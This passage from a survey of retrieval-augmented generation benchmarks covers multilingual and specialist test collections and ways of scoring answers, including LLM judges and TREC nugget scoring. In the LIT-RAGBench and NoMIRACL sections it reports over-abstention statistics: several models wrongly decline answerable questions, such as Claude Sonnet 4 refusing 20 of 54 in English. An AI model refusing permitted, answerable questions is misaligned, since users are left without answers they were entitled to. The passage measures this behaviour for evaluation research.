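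## Choosing languages and subject areas

Most results so far come from English questions about Wikipedia articles, news or web pages. A model that correctly declines to answer in English may guess in Hindi, and a retriever that works on encyclopedia articles may fail on contracts. A benchmark builder who wants to test another language can get the questions and documents in three ways, and the choice determines how to interpret a gap in scores between two languages.

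| Method | Example | What it can show | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect questions and documents separately in each language | RGB, NoMIRACL | Which model is best for speakers of each language | The effect of the language and the difficulty of that language's questions |
| Write one set and translate it | LIT-RAGBench | Whether a model treats the same question differently in two languages | The effect of the language and the quality of the translation |
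| Ask in one language about documents in others | TREC's RAGTIME track | Whether a system can use evidence that its user cannot read | Failures of search and of reading, unless the builder also scores retrieval |

### Questions collected separately in each language

RGB is half English and half Chinese. Chen and colleagues wrote a prompt for each language and used a different retrieval model to choose the passages (all-mpnet-base-v2 for English and m3e-base for Chinese). They keep the two halves in separate files and do not describe matching Chinese questions to English ones. Chinese and English scores may therefore differ because the questions came from different news stories, because one retrieval model picked more confusing distractors, or because the tested model handles one language better.

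The table compares the halves on two of the four tests, in percent. The integration scores are for prompts without distractors.

| Model | Rejection by fixed sentence, English | Chinese | Rejection by ChatGPT's judgement, English | Chinese | Integration, English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24.67 | 5.33 | 45.00 | 43.33 | 55 | 63 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 9.00 | 6.33 | 25.00 | 17.00 | 45 | 60 |
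| ChatGLM2-6B | 10.33 | 6.33 | 41.33 | 36.33 | 34 | 44 |
| Vicuna-7B | 17.00 | 3.37 | 33.33 | 24.67 | 60 | 43 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 31.00 | 8.67 | 35.67 | 25.33 | 55 | 67 |
| BELLE-7B | 5.67 | 5.33 | 32.33 | 13.67 | 40 | 49 |

ChatGPT declined to answer about equally often in English and Chinese, with a difference of five questions out of 300 by its own judgement of the replies. However, it used the requested refusal sentence in more than half of its English refusals and only about one in eight of its Chinese ones. Counting only replies with that sentence makes ChatGPT appear to decline almost five times as often in English, and a program that looks for the sentence would miss many more refusals in Chinese.

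That explanation does not cover the other models. All six also have a lower rejection rate in Chinese when ChatGPT judges the responses, and BELLE-7B's drops by almost 19 points. The Chinese distractors may have been more misleading, or ChatGPT may have missed more refusals written in Chinese.

Comparing models is safer than comparing languages, because all six models answered the same questions within each language. On integration, Vicuna-7B beat Qwen-7B-Chat by 5 points in English but trailed it by 24 in Chinese. Harder Chinese questions would have lowered both models' scores, so they cannot easily explain the reversal. With 100 questions in each language, the 5-point lead could be due to chance, but the 24-point deficit is too large for that.

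Two models answered enough questions correctly from their training alone to qualify for the Chinese counterfactual test. With altered documents, ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 91% to 17% and Qwen-7B-Chat's from 77% to 12%. The published correction rates, 33.33% for ChatGPT and 25.00% for Qwen, mean very little because ChatGPT detected only three errors and Qwen only four, and each corrected one.

NoMIRACL extends the separate-collection method to 18 languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Swahili, Telugu and Yoruba. *Knowing When You Don't Know* (Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues, 2023) follows the procedure of MIRACL, an earlier multilingual dataset for testing retrievers. Native speakers read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article in their language and wrote a question. Three retrievers together then selected passages from that language's Wikipedia, and the annotators judged the relevance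 of up to ten of them.

If none of the passages is relevant, the question goes into the unanswerable set. One such question asks what the AC button on a calculator stands for. The search returned the article on calculators, which does not explain the button. The evidence is missing because an actual search did not find it, whereas RGB and LIT-RAGBench remove the evidence deliberately. The number of unanswerable questions varies widely by language, with 3,814 in Yoruba and 223 in Finnish. The small size of the Yoruba Wikipedia may not explain its high count, since Korean has a far larger Wikipedia and 3,583 unanswerable questions. Thakur and colleagues tested at most 250 questions from each set in each language.

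Models did not have to answer the questions. They only had to reply "Yes, answer is present" or "I don't know", so the benchmark measures whether a model recognises evidence, and its two rates correspond to unsupported answers and over-abstention. The results are for models from 2023 and 2024:

- Llama 2 and Orca-2 claimed to see an answer in more than 88% of the unanswerable cases.
- Mistral and Llama 3 models made that mistake less often, but they failed to recognise the evidence in up to 74.9% of the answerable cases.
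- GPT-4 had the best balance between the two errors.

Some of the errors outside English may come from the test itself. To save money, Thakur and colleagues gave the models only the first 375 tokens of each passage. English passages in MIRACL average about 118 words, which fits easily. But text in some scripts takes many more tokens, so a passage in a language such as Telugu could lose the sentence that made it relevant. The model would then be right to reply "I don't know", but the benchmark would count this as an error. Giving current models the full passages would remove this doubt at little cost.

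Cruz Blandón, Talur and colleagues (2025) built *MEMERAG* by adding written answers to MIRACL's questions. They first removed questions whose answers change with time, such as a living actor's age, because passages written in different years could conflict. They then took 250 questions in each of five languages and had one of five models from 2024 answer each question from five passages, at least one of them relevant. Native speakers labelled every sentence of the answers for faithfulness and relevance. The benchmark is mainly for testing LLM judges against these labels, but the labels also show how faithful and relevant the models' answers are.

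| Language | Average words per answer | Unsupported sentences | Supported by direct paraphrase | Supported by logical conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.3 | 31.5% | 8.5% | 41.2% |
| German | 27.3 | 26.7% | 41.7% | 28.2% |
| Spanish | 52.1 | 32.9% | 25.0% | 30.4% |
| French | 48.7 | 37.8% | 33.7% | 28.0% |
| Hindi | 23.8 | 25.6% | 40.7% | 5.7% |

Hindi answers have the smallest share of unsupported sentences, although models have far less Hindi than English text to learn from. This does not show that the models are more faithful in Hindi, because the questions differ between languages and the Hindi answers are less than half as long as the Spanish ones, which leaves less room for unsupported content.

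The last two columns raise a different problem. Annotators counted 8.5% of the English sentences as direct paraphrase and 41.7% of the German ones. The models may have copied more closely in German, but the English and German annotators may also have drawn the line between paraphrase and inference differently. Three people labelled the same ten answers in each language and agreed well on faithfulness (0.84 to 0.93 on Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect agreement). But agreement was measured only within each language, so it can't show whether standards differed between languages. Having bilingual annotators label a sample in both languages could help show this.

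*MIRAGE-Bench* (2024) also reuses MIRACL, for all 18 languages. It has 11,195 evaluation items and tests only the generator, using passages that MIRACL's annotators had judged. Its scores combine automatic measures with an LLM judge, GPT-4o, which Cruz Blandón and colleagues warn may be biased toward its own answers. NoMIRACL, MEMERAG and MIRAGE-Bench share any weakness in MIRACL's method. For example, all their questions start from the opening of a Wikipedia article, so good results on all three would not show that a model can handle Hindi contracts or Yoruba news.

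### One set of questions in two languages

A translated benchmark keeps the same questions, so a builder can compare a model's results in two languages directly. On LIT-RAGBench, which Itai and colleagues machine-translated from Japanese into English, GPT-5 had the same overall score in both languages, although it got 20 of the 23 reasoning questions right in Japanese and 17 in English.

Refusals differ more. The table shows how many of the 54 answerable questions each model wrongly declined and how many of the 60 abstention questions it handled correctly.

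| Model | Wrongly declined, Japanese | Wrongly declined, English | Abstention correct, Japanese | Abstention correct, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 | 20 | 57 | 58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 12 | 46 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 12 | 36 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 5 | 48 | 53 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 5 | 54 | 56 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2 | 1 | 47 | 52 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 | 4 | 44 | 51 |

Claude Sonnet 4's over-abstention rate rose from 14.8% in Japanese to 37.0% in English. Twelve extra refusals on the same 54 questions are unlikely to be chance, so either the translation removed something needed to answer them or the model abstains more readily in English. The second explanation is likelier, because GPT-4.1 mini declined only one of the English questions and answered most of them correctly, so most must be answerable. Translation may still have had a milder effect. For example, an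 English question and its document might use different words for what was one Japanese term, and the mismatch might lead only a cautious model to abstain.

All 15 models scored higher on abstention in English than in Japanese. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest open model, handled 83% of these questions properly in English and 60% in Japanese, a difference of 14 questions. A company that tested the model only in English would overestimate how well it handles such questions for Japanese users.

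Translation also affects which mistakes a benchmark can reveal. Itai and colleagues report that models working in Japanese often wrote "760 million yen" where the answer was "7.6 billion yen". Japanese groups large numbers in units of ten thousand and a hundred million, so converting between units can cause errors that don't arise in English. A benchmark written in English and then translated would include such cases only by accident.

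Cruz Blandón and colleagues object more broadly that translated text tends to have simpler syntax and word choices than text by native speakers, so it may not represent what users type. They want native benchmarks to complement translated ones, which seems right, because a translated set shows whether a model's behaviour changes with the language, while a native set shows how well the model serves the people who speak it. A benchmark builder could combine the two by writing half of the questions in each of two languages and translating each half into the other, so that both languages have original and translated questions. This would distinguish a model that is weak only on translated text from one that is weak in the language.

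### Questions in one language, documents in others

A Korean user may need an answer that exists only in English. *Retrieval-augmented generation in multilingual settings* (2024) tested this case with non-English questions and passages from English Wikipedia. One multilingual model replied in English to around half of the questions. Adding an instruction to reply in the user's language considerably reduced the problem, but did not eliminate it, and raised the share of reference answers found in the replies. String matching can mark a correct English answer to a Korean question as wrong because it doesn't match the Korean reference. The study therefore separately reports how often the model used the right language, as any benchmark of this kind needs to do.

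Since 2025, TREC has run a track on the reverse case, in which requests are in English and documents are in several languages. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of about a million news articles in each of Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian, from August 2021 to July 2024. Systems write a report in English and cite the articles that support each sentence. In a typical request, an archaeologist preparing an expedition asks for a report on theories about how the Incas built Machu Picchu.

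Few people read all four languages, so the scoring needed some planning. NIST assessors worked in pairs, and each of them could read English and one other language. They kept a request only if they found important facts in at least two languages. They translated the useful facts into English, and from those facts they wrote nuggets, short questions with answers that a good report should cover. A report then gets two scores:

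sentence support = sentences fully supported by every document they cite / all sentences

nugget coverage = nuggets stated in a supported sentence / all nuggets

Thirteen teams took part. In the human assessment of the short reports, which were limited to 2,000 characters, the best multilingual run covered only 23% of the nuggets. A different run had the best sentence support, at 64%, and the organisers' own baseline had the highest combined score.

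Lawrie and colleagues conclude that accurate citation is quickly becoming a solved problem. Their automatic scores support this conclusion better than their human ones do. One run had a sentence support of 96% by the automatic method and 56% in the human assessment, though an LLM judge filled in about a third of the citation judgements after an error in assigning the work.

English articles made up a quarter of the collection, but in the short reports they made up between a third and 60% of the citations for eight of the nine teams, and all of the citations for the ninth. Retrievers may favour documents in the language of the request, or the English press may have published more on these subjects. The assessors' relevance labels make it possible to find out which, by comparing each system's citations with the share of relevant articles in each language.

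RAGTIME includes a separate retrieval task, so researchers can tell whether a system failed to find foreign-language articles or failed to use them. It is less useful for measuring how much harder the multilingual setting is, because no team entered both the multilingual report task and its English-only version. Differences between results on the two versions therefore also reflect differences between teams.

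For 2026, Lawrie and colleagues announced that the track would drop the English-only version, which removes even this weak comparison. Spanish will replace Arabic, so 2025 and 2026 scores will not be directly comparable. In a new task, systems will list the questions that a report should answer, and the list will be scored against the assessors' nuggets. The results could help explain the low coverage, because a system that doesn't know what a report should include won't search for it.

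*Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) uses a cross-lingual version of BrowseComp-Plus to evaluate retrievers and agents that run their own searches.

### What specialist collections add

Wikipedia is public, its articles are mostly short and self-contained, and almost every language model has been trained on it. A collection of contracts, patient guidelines or annual reports can differ in all three ways, but a specialist subject does not guarantee these differences.

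MIRAGE, a 2024 medical benchmark by Xiong, Jin and colleagues (unrelated to MIRAGE-Bench), combines 7,663 questions from five existing medical datasets, including licensing-exam questions. Systems can search research abstracts, textbooks, clinical reference articles and Wikipedia, so researchers can compare collections as well as retrievers. The retriever receives the question without its answer options, as it would if a doctor had typed it. Retrieval raised the accuracy of the six models tested by up to 18%, but the questions are public and multiple-choice, so knowledge leakage is likely. MIRAGE tests whether specialist sources help a model that can already answer many medical questions, and it is a poor guide to performance on a hospital's own records.

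DomainRAG, a Chinese benchmark from the same year, uses documents about university admissions, a subject with many local details that models are unlikely to have learned. Models did badly on it without documents. The six abilities it tests include handling a conversation, reading the structure of a web page and answering date-dependent questions. *RGB 整理*, a set of notes on RGB and related benchmarks, adds that GPT-4 generated the questions and that the tests vary the number of noise documents. Admissions rules suit such a test because last year's page looks almost the same as this year's but gives a different deadline.

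Benchmarks also differ in document length. LoRAG covers legal, financial and literary documents in English and Chinese, and *Benchmark dataset for retrieval-augmented generation on long documents* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives their average length as 57,000 tokens in English and 76,000 in Chinese. Split into 512-token passages, an average English document would yield about 111 pieces, all on the same subject and full of the same names. A retriever that has found the right contract must still find the right clause, whereas in the Wikipedia datasets finding the right article is usually most of the difficulty.

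To produce questions at scale, Liu and colleagues had a program pick out a focal segment of each document and build questions and answers around it. They tested retrievers and generators separately and found that retrievers had trouble locating the evidence within long documents, while generators struggled to be both relevant and concise. Building a question around one segment makes the evidence easy to label, but the question is unlikely to require evidence from several pages. Lawyers often need a definition from one page, a rule from another and an exception from a third.

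The generators in LoRAG's experiments, such as Llama 2 7B and Claude 2, date from 2023. Many current models can read a 57,000-token document whole, so a developer with one long contract may not need a retriever. UDA, an earlier benchmark described in *RGB 整理*, compares several RAG methods with models that read the long text directly. It uses 2,965 real documents from finance, academic research and general knowledge, with 29,590 question-answer pairs annotated by experts. For a company with thousands of contracts, reading everything is still impractical, and the relevant test is whether the system can find one clause among thousands of near-identical ones. LoRAG's documents could be used for that test if a benchmark builder pooled them into one collection and wrote questions that name the parties to a contract but not the file.

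## Scoring the answers

The best way to score an answer depends mainly on its length. A program can compare a name or a date with a reference string. A paragraph makes several claims, some of which may be wrong or unsupported, so newer methods check each claim separately. Reports of several hundred words rarely have a single reference answer, so TREC's assessors list the facts that a good report should contain. LLM judges now do much of this work, and the choice of judge can change the result.

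### Short answers

Exact match suits systems that reply with a bare name, but chat models usually reply in sentences. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (Adlakha et al., 2023) tested four models from 2022 and 2023 on questions from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and the conversational dataset TopiOCQA. Graduate students marked 1,200 of the replies to questions for which the retriever had found the gold passage. They judged 961 correct, but exact match credited only 22% of those.

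Length caused most of the failures. One HotpotQA question asks at which theatre the composer of the musical "Big Fish" is a resident artist. The reference answer is "Ars Nova Theater", and a model that named the theatre in a full sentence scored zero. Of the 448 correct replies with an F1 of 0.3 or less, 61% were more elaborate than the reference. Another 11% answered open-ended questions, such as what the Watergate scandal was, in different words from the reference.

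Adlakha and colleagues recommend using only the recall part of F1, because recall does not penalise extra words. On Natural Questions, switching from F1 to recall reverses the ranking of the models.

| Model | Exact match | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder, trained on the dataset | 46.6 | 53.9 | 54.5 |
| Flan-T5 | 41.2 | 50.6 | 54.0 |
| Alpaca | 8.8 | 19.5 | 48.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 | 16.2 | 58.0 |
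| Llama 2 7B | 0.6 | 9.8 | 59.3 |

Exact match largely rewards using the dataset's short answer format, which Fusion-in-Decoder had learned. But recall, like RGB's accuracy measure, gives full credit to a reply that names both Gurnah and Ernaux, even if only one is correct.

An LLM judge can catch such hedging. Given the same reference answers, GPT-4 credited 89% of the replies the students had marked correct and 13% of those they had marked wrong. The models were right 80% of the time by the students' marks. GPT-4's marks would give about 74%, and exact match about 18%. GPT-4's marks also had the highest rank correlation with the students', at 0.67, against 0.60 for recall and 0.27 for exact match.

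Errors in the reference answer carry over into the judge's scores. GPT-4 had the most trouble with open-ended questions, where one reference cannot cover every good answer. Results also depend on how a benchmark detects refusals. RGB measured different rejection rates when it matched an exact phrase and when it used a judge.

### True answers and faithful answers

Faithfulness measures whether a reply came from the documents, which comparing it with a reference answer doesn't test. For a system given only the altered Nobel report, "Haruki Murakami" is a faithful answer even though it is false, and the correct answer, "Annie Ernaux", is unfaithful. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024), a survey, also distinguishes faithfulness from correctness.

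The two properties also diverge when the documents are unaltered. *The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on 10,000 Natural Questions items. With the same retriever, all three answered about 27% correctly. The paper also measured how often each model behaved as intended, which meant answering correctly when the retriever had found the gold document and declining when it had not. That rate was 16% for Apertus 8B, 36% for Gemma 3 12B and 45% for Qwen3.5 9B.

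When the retriever failed and the models answered anyway, they were right 18% to 28% of the time. The correct answers came either from the models' memory or from passages that contained the answer but were not labelled as gold.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

RAGAS, which Es, James and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Ragas*, measures faithfulness without a reference answer. Suppose the supplied report names the French writer Annie Ernaux as the winner, and the system replies, "Annie Ernaux, who is French and was born in 1940, won the prize." A language model first splits the reply into short statements:

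- Annie Ernaux won the prize.
- Annie Ernaux is French.
- Annie Ernaux was born in 1940.

The model then checks each statement against the documents, explaining its reasoning briefly before it answers yes or no. The score is:

faithfulness = statements the documents support / all statements

The report does not give Ernaux's year of birth, so the reply scores 2/3, although all three statements are true.

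RAGAS has two other measures. Context relevance is the share of retrieved sentences needed to answer the question. For answer relevance, a language model writes questions that the reply would answer, and a program measures how similar they are to the user's question. By design, this measure does not account for whether the reply is true. A full sentence naming Murakami as the winner would lead to almost the same questions as one naming Ernaux.

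Es and colleagues tested the measures on 50 Wikipedia pages about recent events. ChatGPT answered a question about each page with and without the page's introduction, and people chose the more faithful answer. RAGAS matched their choices 95% of the time, against 72% when ChatGPT scored each answer out of ten, so splitting the answer into statements helped. But it is fairly easy to tell an answer based on a page from one written without it, so the test is weak evidence that RAGAS can detect one unsupported detail in an otherwise faithful answer. Agreement was lower for answer relevance (78%) and context relevance (70%).

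*ragR* (2026), an R package based on RAGAS, uses a different set of measures from the 2023 method: context precision, context recall, faithfulness and answer relevance. Its records also include a reference answer, which the 2023 method did not use. Two results labelled "RAGAS" may therefore not be comparable.

Saad-Falcon, Khattab and colleagues (2023), in *ARES*, criticise RAGAS for relying on fixed prompts, which adapt poorly to new subjects and give no guarantee of quality. ARES instead trains a small judge for each of the three original measures:

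1. A language model writes questions and answers from the developer's own documents.
2. The program adds bad examples, such as unrelated passages and answers that contradict the passage.
3. A small model learns to tell good examples from bad ones.
4. People label at least 150 examples, which the program uses to correct the judge's average error.

The correction uses a statistical method called prediction-powered inference. Suppose the judge marks 80% of 5,000 answers as faithful. On 300 answers that people have also labelled, the judge marks 82% as faithful and the people mark 75%. The judge's rate is 7 points too high on those 300, so the corrected estimate for the system is 80 − 7 = 73%, with a margin of error.

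The correction makes the average more accurate but does not fix individual verdicts. On a set of conversations about Wikipedia articles, the ARES judge was right about only 62.5% of the answers, yet ARES estimated that 47.8% of them were faithful, close to the true 45.8%. A developer could use such a judge to compare systems, but it is too inaccurate for flagging individual answers to users.

To test how well ARES ranks systems, Saad-Falcon and colleagues built nine artificial systems for each dataset, with known success rates from 70% to 90%. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ:

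τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means two rankings are identical. ARES's τ was higher than RAGAS's by 0.065 on context relevance and 0.132 on answer relevance. Nine systems make 36 pairs, and reversing one pair changes τ by 0.056, so ARES ordered only one or two more pairs correctly on average. It used 300 human labels, whereas labelling 150 answers from each system would have taken 1,350. But judges trained on English questions ranked systems poorly in other languages (a τ of 0.33) and on code (0.28).

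*RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses both the documents and a reference answer. A language model splits the system's answer into claims and checks each claim against the reference and the retrieved passages. The table shows how the claims divided for the paper's best system, GPT-4 with a learned retriever, averaged over ten datasets.

| In the reference answer? | In the retrieved passages? | RAGChecker's name | Share of claims |
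|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Correct and supported | 60.6% |
| Yes | No | Self-knowledge | 1.4% |
| No | Yes, in a passage that also has useful facts | Relevant noise | 28.9% |
| No | Yes, in a passage with no useful facts | Irrelevant noise | 3.5% |
| No | No | Hallucination | 5.7% |

The system's faithfulness was 92.9%, but only 62% of its claims matched the reference. Most of the mismatched claims (28.9% of all claims) came from passages that were worth retrieving, so a stricter retriever would not have removed them. Some of these claims are probably harmless, however, because RAGChecker counts even an accurate claim as incorrect if it is missing from the reference answer, and for six of the ten datasets the reference was a short answer that GPT-4 had expanded.

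RAGChecker can also score a retriever without gold-document labels, by counting how many of the reference answer's claims appear in the retrieved passages. The learned retriever's passages contained 83.5% of these claims, and GPT-4 used about 60% of the claims they contained. Retrieving 20 passages instead of 5 raised faithfulness from 88.1% to 92.2%, but slightly raised the share of claims that came from noise.

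Ru and colleagues had people compare 280 pairs of answers and correlated their preferences with the scores of several tools. RAGChecker's scores correlated with the overall preference at 0.62, against 0.48 for the best RAGAS measure and 0.18 for the best ARES one. The preferences of two people judging the same pairs correlated at 0.70. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ARES, since its relevance judge gives only a yes or no and cannot show which of two relevant answers is better. RAGChecker's lead over RAGAS is smaller by rank correlation, at 0.61 against 0.57.

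### Labelled answers for testing the judges

Researchers need answers with known faults to test these tools. For *RAGTruth* (2024), annotators marked the unsupported words in nearly 18,000 answers. *LUMINA* (2025) reports that 15,090 of these are for training and 2,700 for testing, and that the tasks are question answering, news summarisation and turning data into text. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2 each answered every prompt. With word-level labels, researchers can check whether a detector finds the unsupported phrase or only flags the whole answer.

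Researchers often don't use all of this detail. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports RAGTruth results only for whole answers. RAGTruth's answers come from 2023 models, so a detector that does well on them may miss the subtler errors of current models.

*RAGBench* (2024) is larger, with about 100,000 examples, but a language model wrote its labels. It defines four measures. Suppose the retriever returns ten sentences of equal length, four of which are relevant to the question, and the model uses five, including three of the relevant ones.

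| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Share of the retrieved text that is relevant to the question | 4/10 |
| Utilization | Share of the retrieved text that the model used | 5/10 |
| Completeness | Share of the relevant text that the model used | 3/4 |
| Adherence | Whether the documents support the answer (faithfulness) | Needs a check of the answer itself |

Low relevance suggests a problem with the retriever, and low completeness suggests a problem with the generator. The team reports that its labels correlate highly with human judgements, and that a 400-million-parameter model trained on them performs competitively with much larger LLM judges. But a language model produced those labels, and the small model learned to imitate its judgements, so RAGTruth's human labels are a more independent test.

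### Nuggets and citations in the TREC RAG track

TREC's RAG track deals with longer answers. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, describe its second edition, which had 105 requests, called narratives. A language model wrote them from groups of related search queries. One asks about the social impact of sport, including athletes' pay, inclusion and business, and about how equipment and training are changing. The documents are passages from a large collection of web pages. Teams could enter four tasks:

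- Retrieval: return the 100 best passages for each narrative.
- Augmented generation: write an answer from passages that the organisers supply.
- Retrieval-augmented generation: find the passages and write the answer.
- Relevance judgement: grade passages from 0 to 4, as an assessor would.

Answers could have up to 400 words, and each sentence could cite passages. To score an answer's coverage, assessors use nuggets, which here are short statements and not questions as in RAGTIME. A "vital" nugget is essential, and an "okay" one is useful but optional. On sport, one vital nugget was that athletes' pay is highly unequal and controversial. The assessor decides whether the answer supports each nugget fully, partly or not at all. The main score is:

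strict vital recall = vital nuggets fully supported / all vital nuggets

Suppose a narrative has six vital nuggets, and an answer fully supports four, partly supports one and omits one. Its strict vital recall is 4/6, or 0.67. Half credit for the partial match raises it to 4.5/6, or 0.75. Nuggets labeled "okay" don't affect either score.

Nugget recall does not penalise false or irrelevant sentences, unlike the scores that subtract points for wrong answers. TREC therefore also checks citations. An assessor reads each sentence beside the first passage it cites and gives 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Suppose an answer has three sentences, one with full support, one with partial support and one without a citation:

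weighted precision = (1 + 0.5) / 2 citations = 0.75

weighted recall = (1 + 0.5) / 3 sentences = 0.5

Precision measures how far a reader can trust the citations, and recall measures how much of the answer the citations cover. Checking only the first citation saves time, but a sentence that combines facts from two passages can then be rated partially supported at best.

The assessors chose the 22 narratives they judged by preference, so the sample is not random. They marked 20 runs (a run is one system's full set of answers) entirely by hand. The best run had a strict vital recall of 0.39.

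Upadhyay and colleagues then replaced parts of the human work with models. When GPT-4.1 matched answers to the same human-edited nuggets, all 20 runs scored higher than they had with the assessors, by 0.09 on average (0.34 against 0.25). The order of the runs changed much less, with 14 of the 190 pairs reversed in the published scores (a τ of about 0.84). For strict vital recall, agreement was weaker when models also wrote the nuggets, and weakest when they also chose the relevant documents.

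The organisers also found a high τ between assessors and GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on citation support. In both cases, agreement was better for whole runs than for single narratives, and it was poor for single passages. In the relevance task, the best entries matched the assessors' grades only 30% to 34% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing among five grades.

### The 2026 edition

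The track changed in 2026, according to participants' papers. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports 119 narratives, a collection of more than 550 million documents and a limit of 1,024 words per report. According to *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG*, the organisers dropped the task that supplied passages to participants, which removes the cleanest way to separate writing problems from search problems. Each sentence could have up to three citations.

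The papers give results for two batches, of 17 and 25 narratives. In batch 1, coverage meant the share of items on a human-written rubric that a report fully supported. Batch 2 instead used two sets of nuggets, one written by people and one generated by a program. GPT-6.1 Sol judged whether each report supported the items on all three lists, so even the scores based on human-written lists depend on an LLM judge. NIST's assessors also compared reports side by side, and the organisers turned the results into ratings, where a higher number means people preferred the run more often. The ratings are not comparable between batches.

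| Run | Vital coverage, batch 1 rubric | Vital coverage, batch 2 human nuggets | Vital coverage, batch 2 automatic nuggets | Human rating, batch 1 | Human rating, batch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMIT with GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.892 | 0.684 | 0.649 | 1,063 | 1,125 |
| RMIT with GLM-5, an open-weight model | 0.853 | 0.550 | 0.288 | 1,213 | 1,049 |
| DM-Lab | 0.536 | 0.461 | 0.077 | 975 | 940 |
| Track median | 0.716 | 0.488 | 0.155 | – | – |
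| Track maximum | 0.892 | 0.729 | 0.666 | – | – |

Scores depended heavily on the source of the nuggets. DM-Lab's reports scored 0.461 on human-written nuggets, close to the median, but only 0.077 on automatic ones for the same narratives. Zendel and colleagues found that longer reports did better, especially on the automatic nuggets, where the correlation between length and coverage was 0.72. Length cannot fully explain DM-Lab's low automatic score, since its reports averaged 996 words.

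Human preferences did not follow coverage either. In batch 1, assessors preferred the GLM-5 reports to the GPT-5.6 Sol reports on 13 of 17 narratives, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.006). On a narrative about school safety, the GLM-5 report covered 25% of the vital items and the GPT-5.6 Sol report covered 75%, but assessors preferred the GLM-5 report in 13 of its 14 comparisons and the GPT-5.6 Sol report in 6 of its 14. A GLM-5 report cost about $0.52 to produce, compared with $2.82 for a GPT-5.6 Sol report.

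The GLM-5 reports were shorter and easier to read on almost every narrative, which may be why people liked them. But the narratives where readability differed most were not those where preference differed most. The preference reversed in batch 2, though that could be chance (p = 0.11). Assessors in batch 1 judged the reports as a whole, while those in batch 2 wrote nuggets from the documents before comparing the reports. Listing facts may have led them to value coverage more, but the two batches also used different narratives, so the two effects can't be separated.

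A team can improve its citation score without improving its report. DM-Lab used a model to delete citations that did not support their sentences, which raised precision from 0.725 to 0.926 in its own tests and left recall at 0.731. But the sentences stayed in the report, and 24% of the sentences DM-Lab submitted had no citation. Rewriting or deleting an unsupported sentence would help the reader more.

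### How far to trust an LLM judge

Before submitting their runs, Zendel and colleagues also tested the judges by comparing one of their systems with the organisers' baseline on 20 topics, changing only the model that chose the better report. Their system won 17.5% of the time with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, 25.0% with GPT-5.6 Terra and 45.0% with GPT-5.6 Luna. The largest gap amounts to only five or six topics, but a developer who saw only Luna's verdicts would think the system nearly level with the baseline. Some judges were also more closely related than others to the systems being compared, so they may have favoured familiar writing.

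The order of the reports also affected the verdicts. In a test of two of the team's systems on all 119 narratives, one won 38% of the decided comparisons when its report came first and 77% when it came second. Running each comparison in both orders balances this bias, but the gap shows that many verdicts depended more on order than on quality.

There is still a good case for LLM judges. Human marking is so slow that NIST covered 22 of 105 narratives in 2025, while a model can mark every answer from every run. People also disagree with each other. For example, the correlation between Ru and colleagues' annotators was 0.70. If a judge overrates every system equally, the ranking doesn't change, and GPT-4.1 came close to this in 2025. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Walden and colleagues, 2026) cites a τ of 0.87 between automatic and human nugget scoring in the 2024 track.

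That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a few very poor systems are easy to rank and raise the τ. Li and colleagues describe an analysis by Clarke and Dietz in which the τ between automatic and human assessment fell from 0.89 for all 75 systems to 0.51 for the top 20. At 0.51, a judge orders about one pair in four differently from people, and the top systems are the ones developers most want to compare.

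A second danger is circular judging, in which the same model, or a similar prompt, both writes and grades the answers. Li and colleagues tried to reduce it by using a different company's model to write nuggets from the source documents. Their nuggets are questions with a set of accepted answers, so "305 feet" and "93 metres" both count for the height of the Statue of Liberty. On multilingual report tasks, the resulting ranking correlated with the ranking from human-written nuggets at a τ of 0.73, but with fully human scoring at only 0.51. A model can therefore still make errors when it matches good automatic nuggets to a report.

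Calibration with human labels is the most practical remedy. Von Däniken and colleagues extend the idea behind ARES by treating each verdict of an LLM judge as a noisy measurement and estimating its error rates from a smaller set of human labels. They also found that labels for whether retrieval succeeded were more useful than labels for whether the final answer was correct when estimating how often a model answers when it should and declines when it should.

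## Judging whether a score carries over to a system in use

Even an accurate score measures only how a system did on the benchmark's questions, while a company choosing a system wants to know how it will do on its users' questions. Language models wrote most of the questions for RGB, CRUD-RAG, MultiHop-RAG and OKBench, usually starting from a document that contained the answer. Users start with a problem, may not know which document would help, and type a few words.

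### Questions from a generator and questions from students

Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, measured the difference for a chatbot that answers questions about timetables, scholarships and procedures at a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology. Google's Gemini Notebook wrote 1,851 synthetic questions from the faculty's web pages and PDF files. Before the chatbot went into use, a survey of 89 students about what they had recently needed to know yielded 322 authentic questions. Two people who knew the collection well then looked for a page that answered each of these questions and found one for 165. For the students' questions, the table's row on sources and its last row use only those 165.

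| Dimension | Synthetic questions | Students' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Topics: share of the three most common | 37.3% | 59.0% |
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Sources needed | 165 pages or files; the top three cover 15.1% of questions | 53; the top three cover 44.4% |
| Questions that one static page answers | 100% | 51% |
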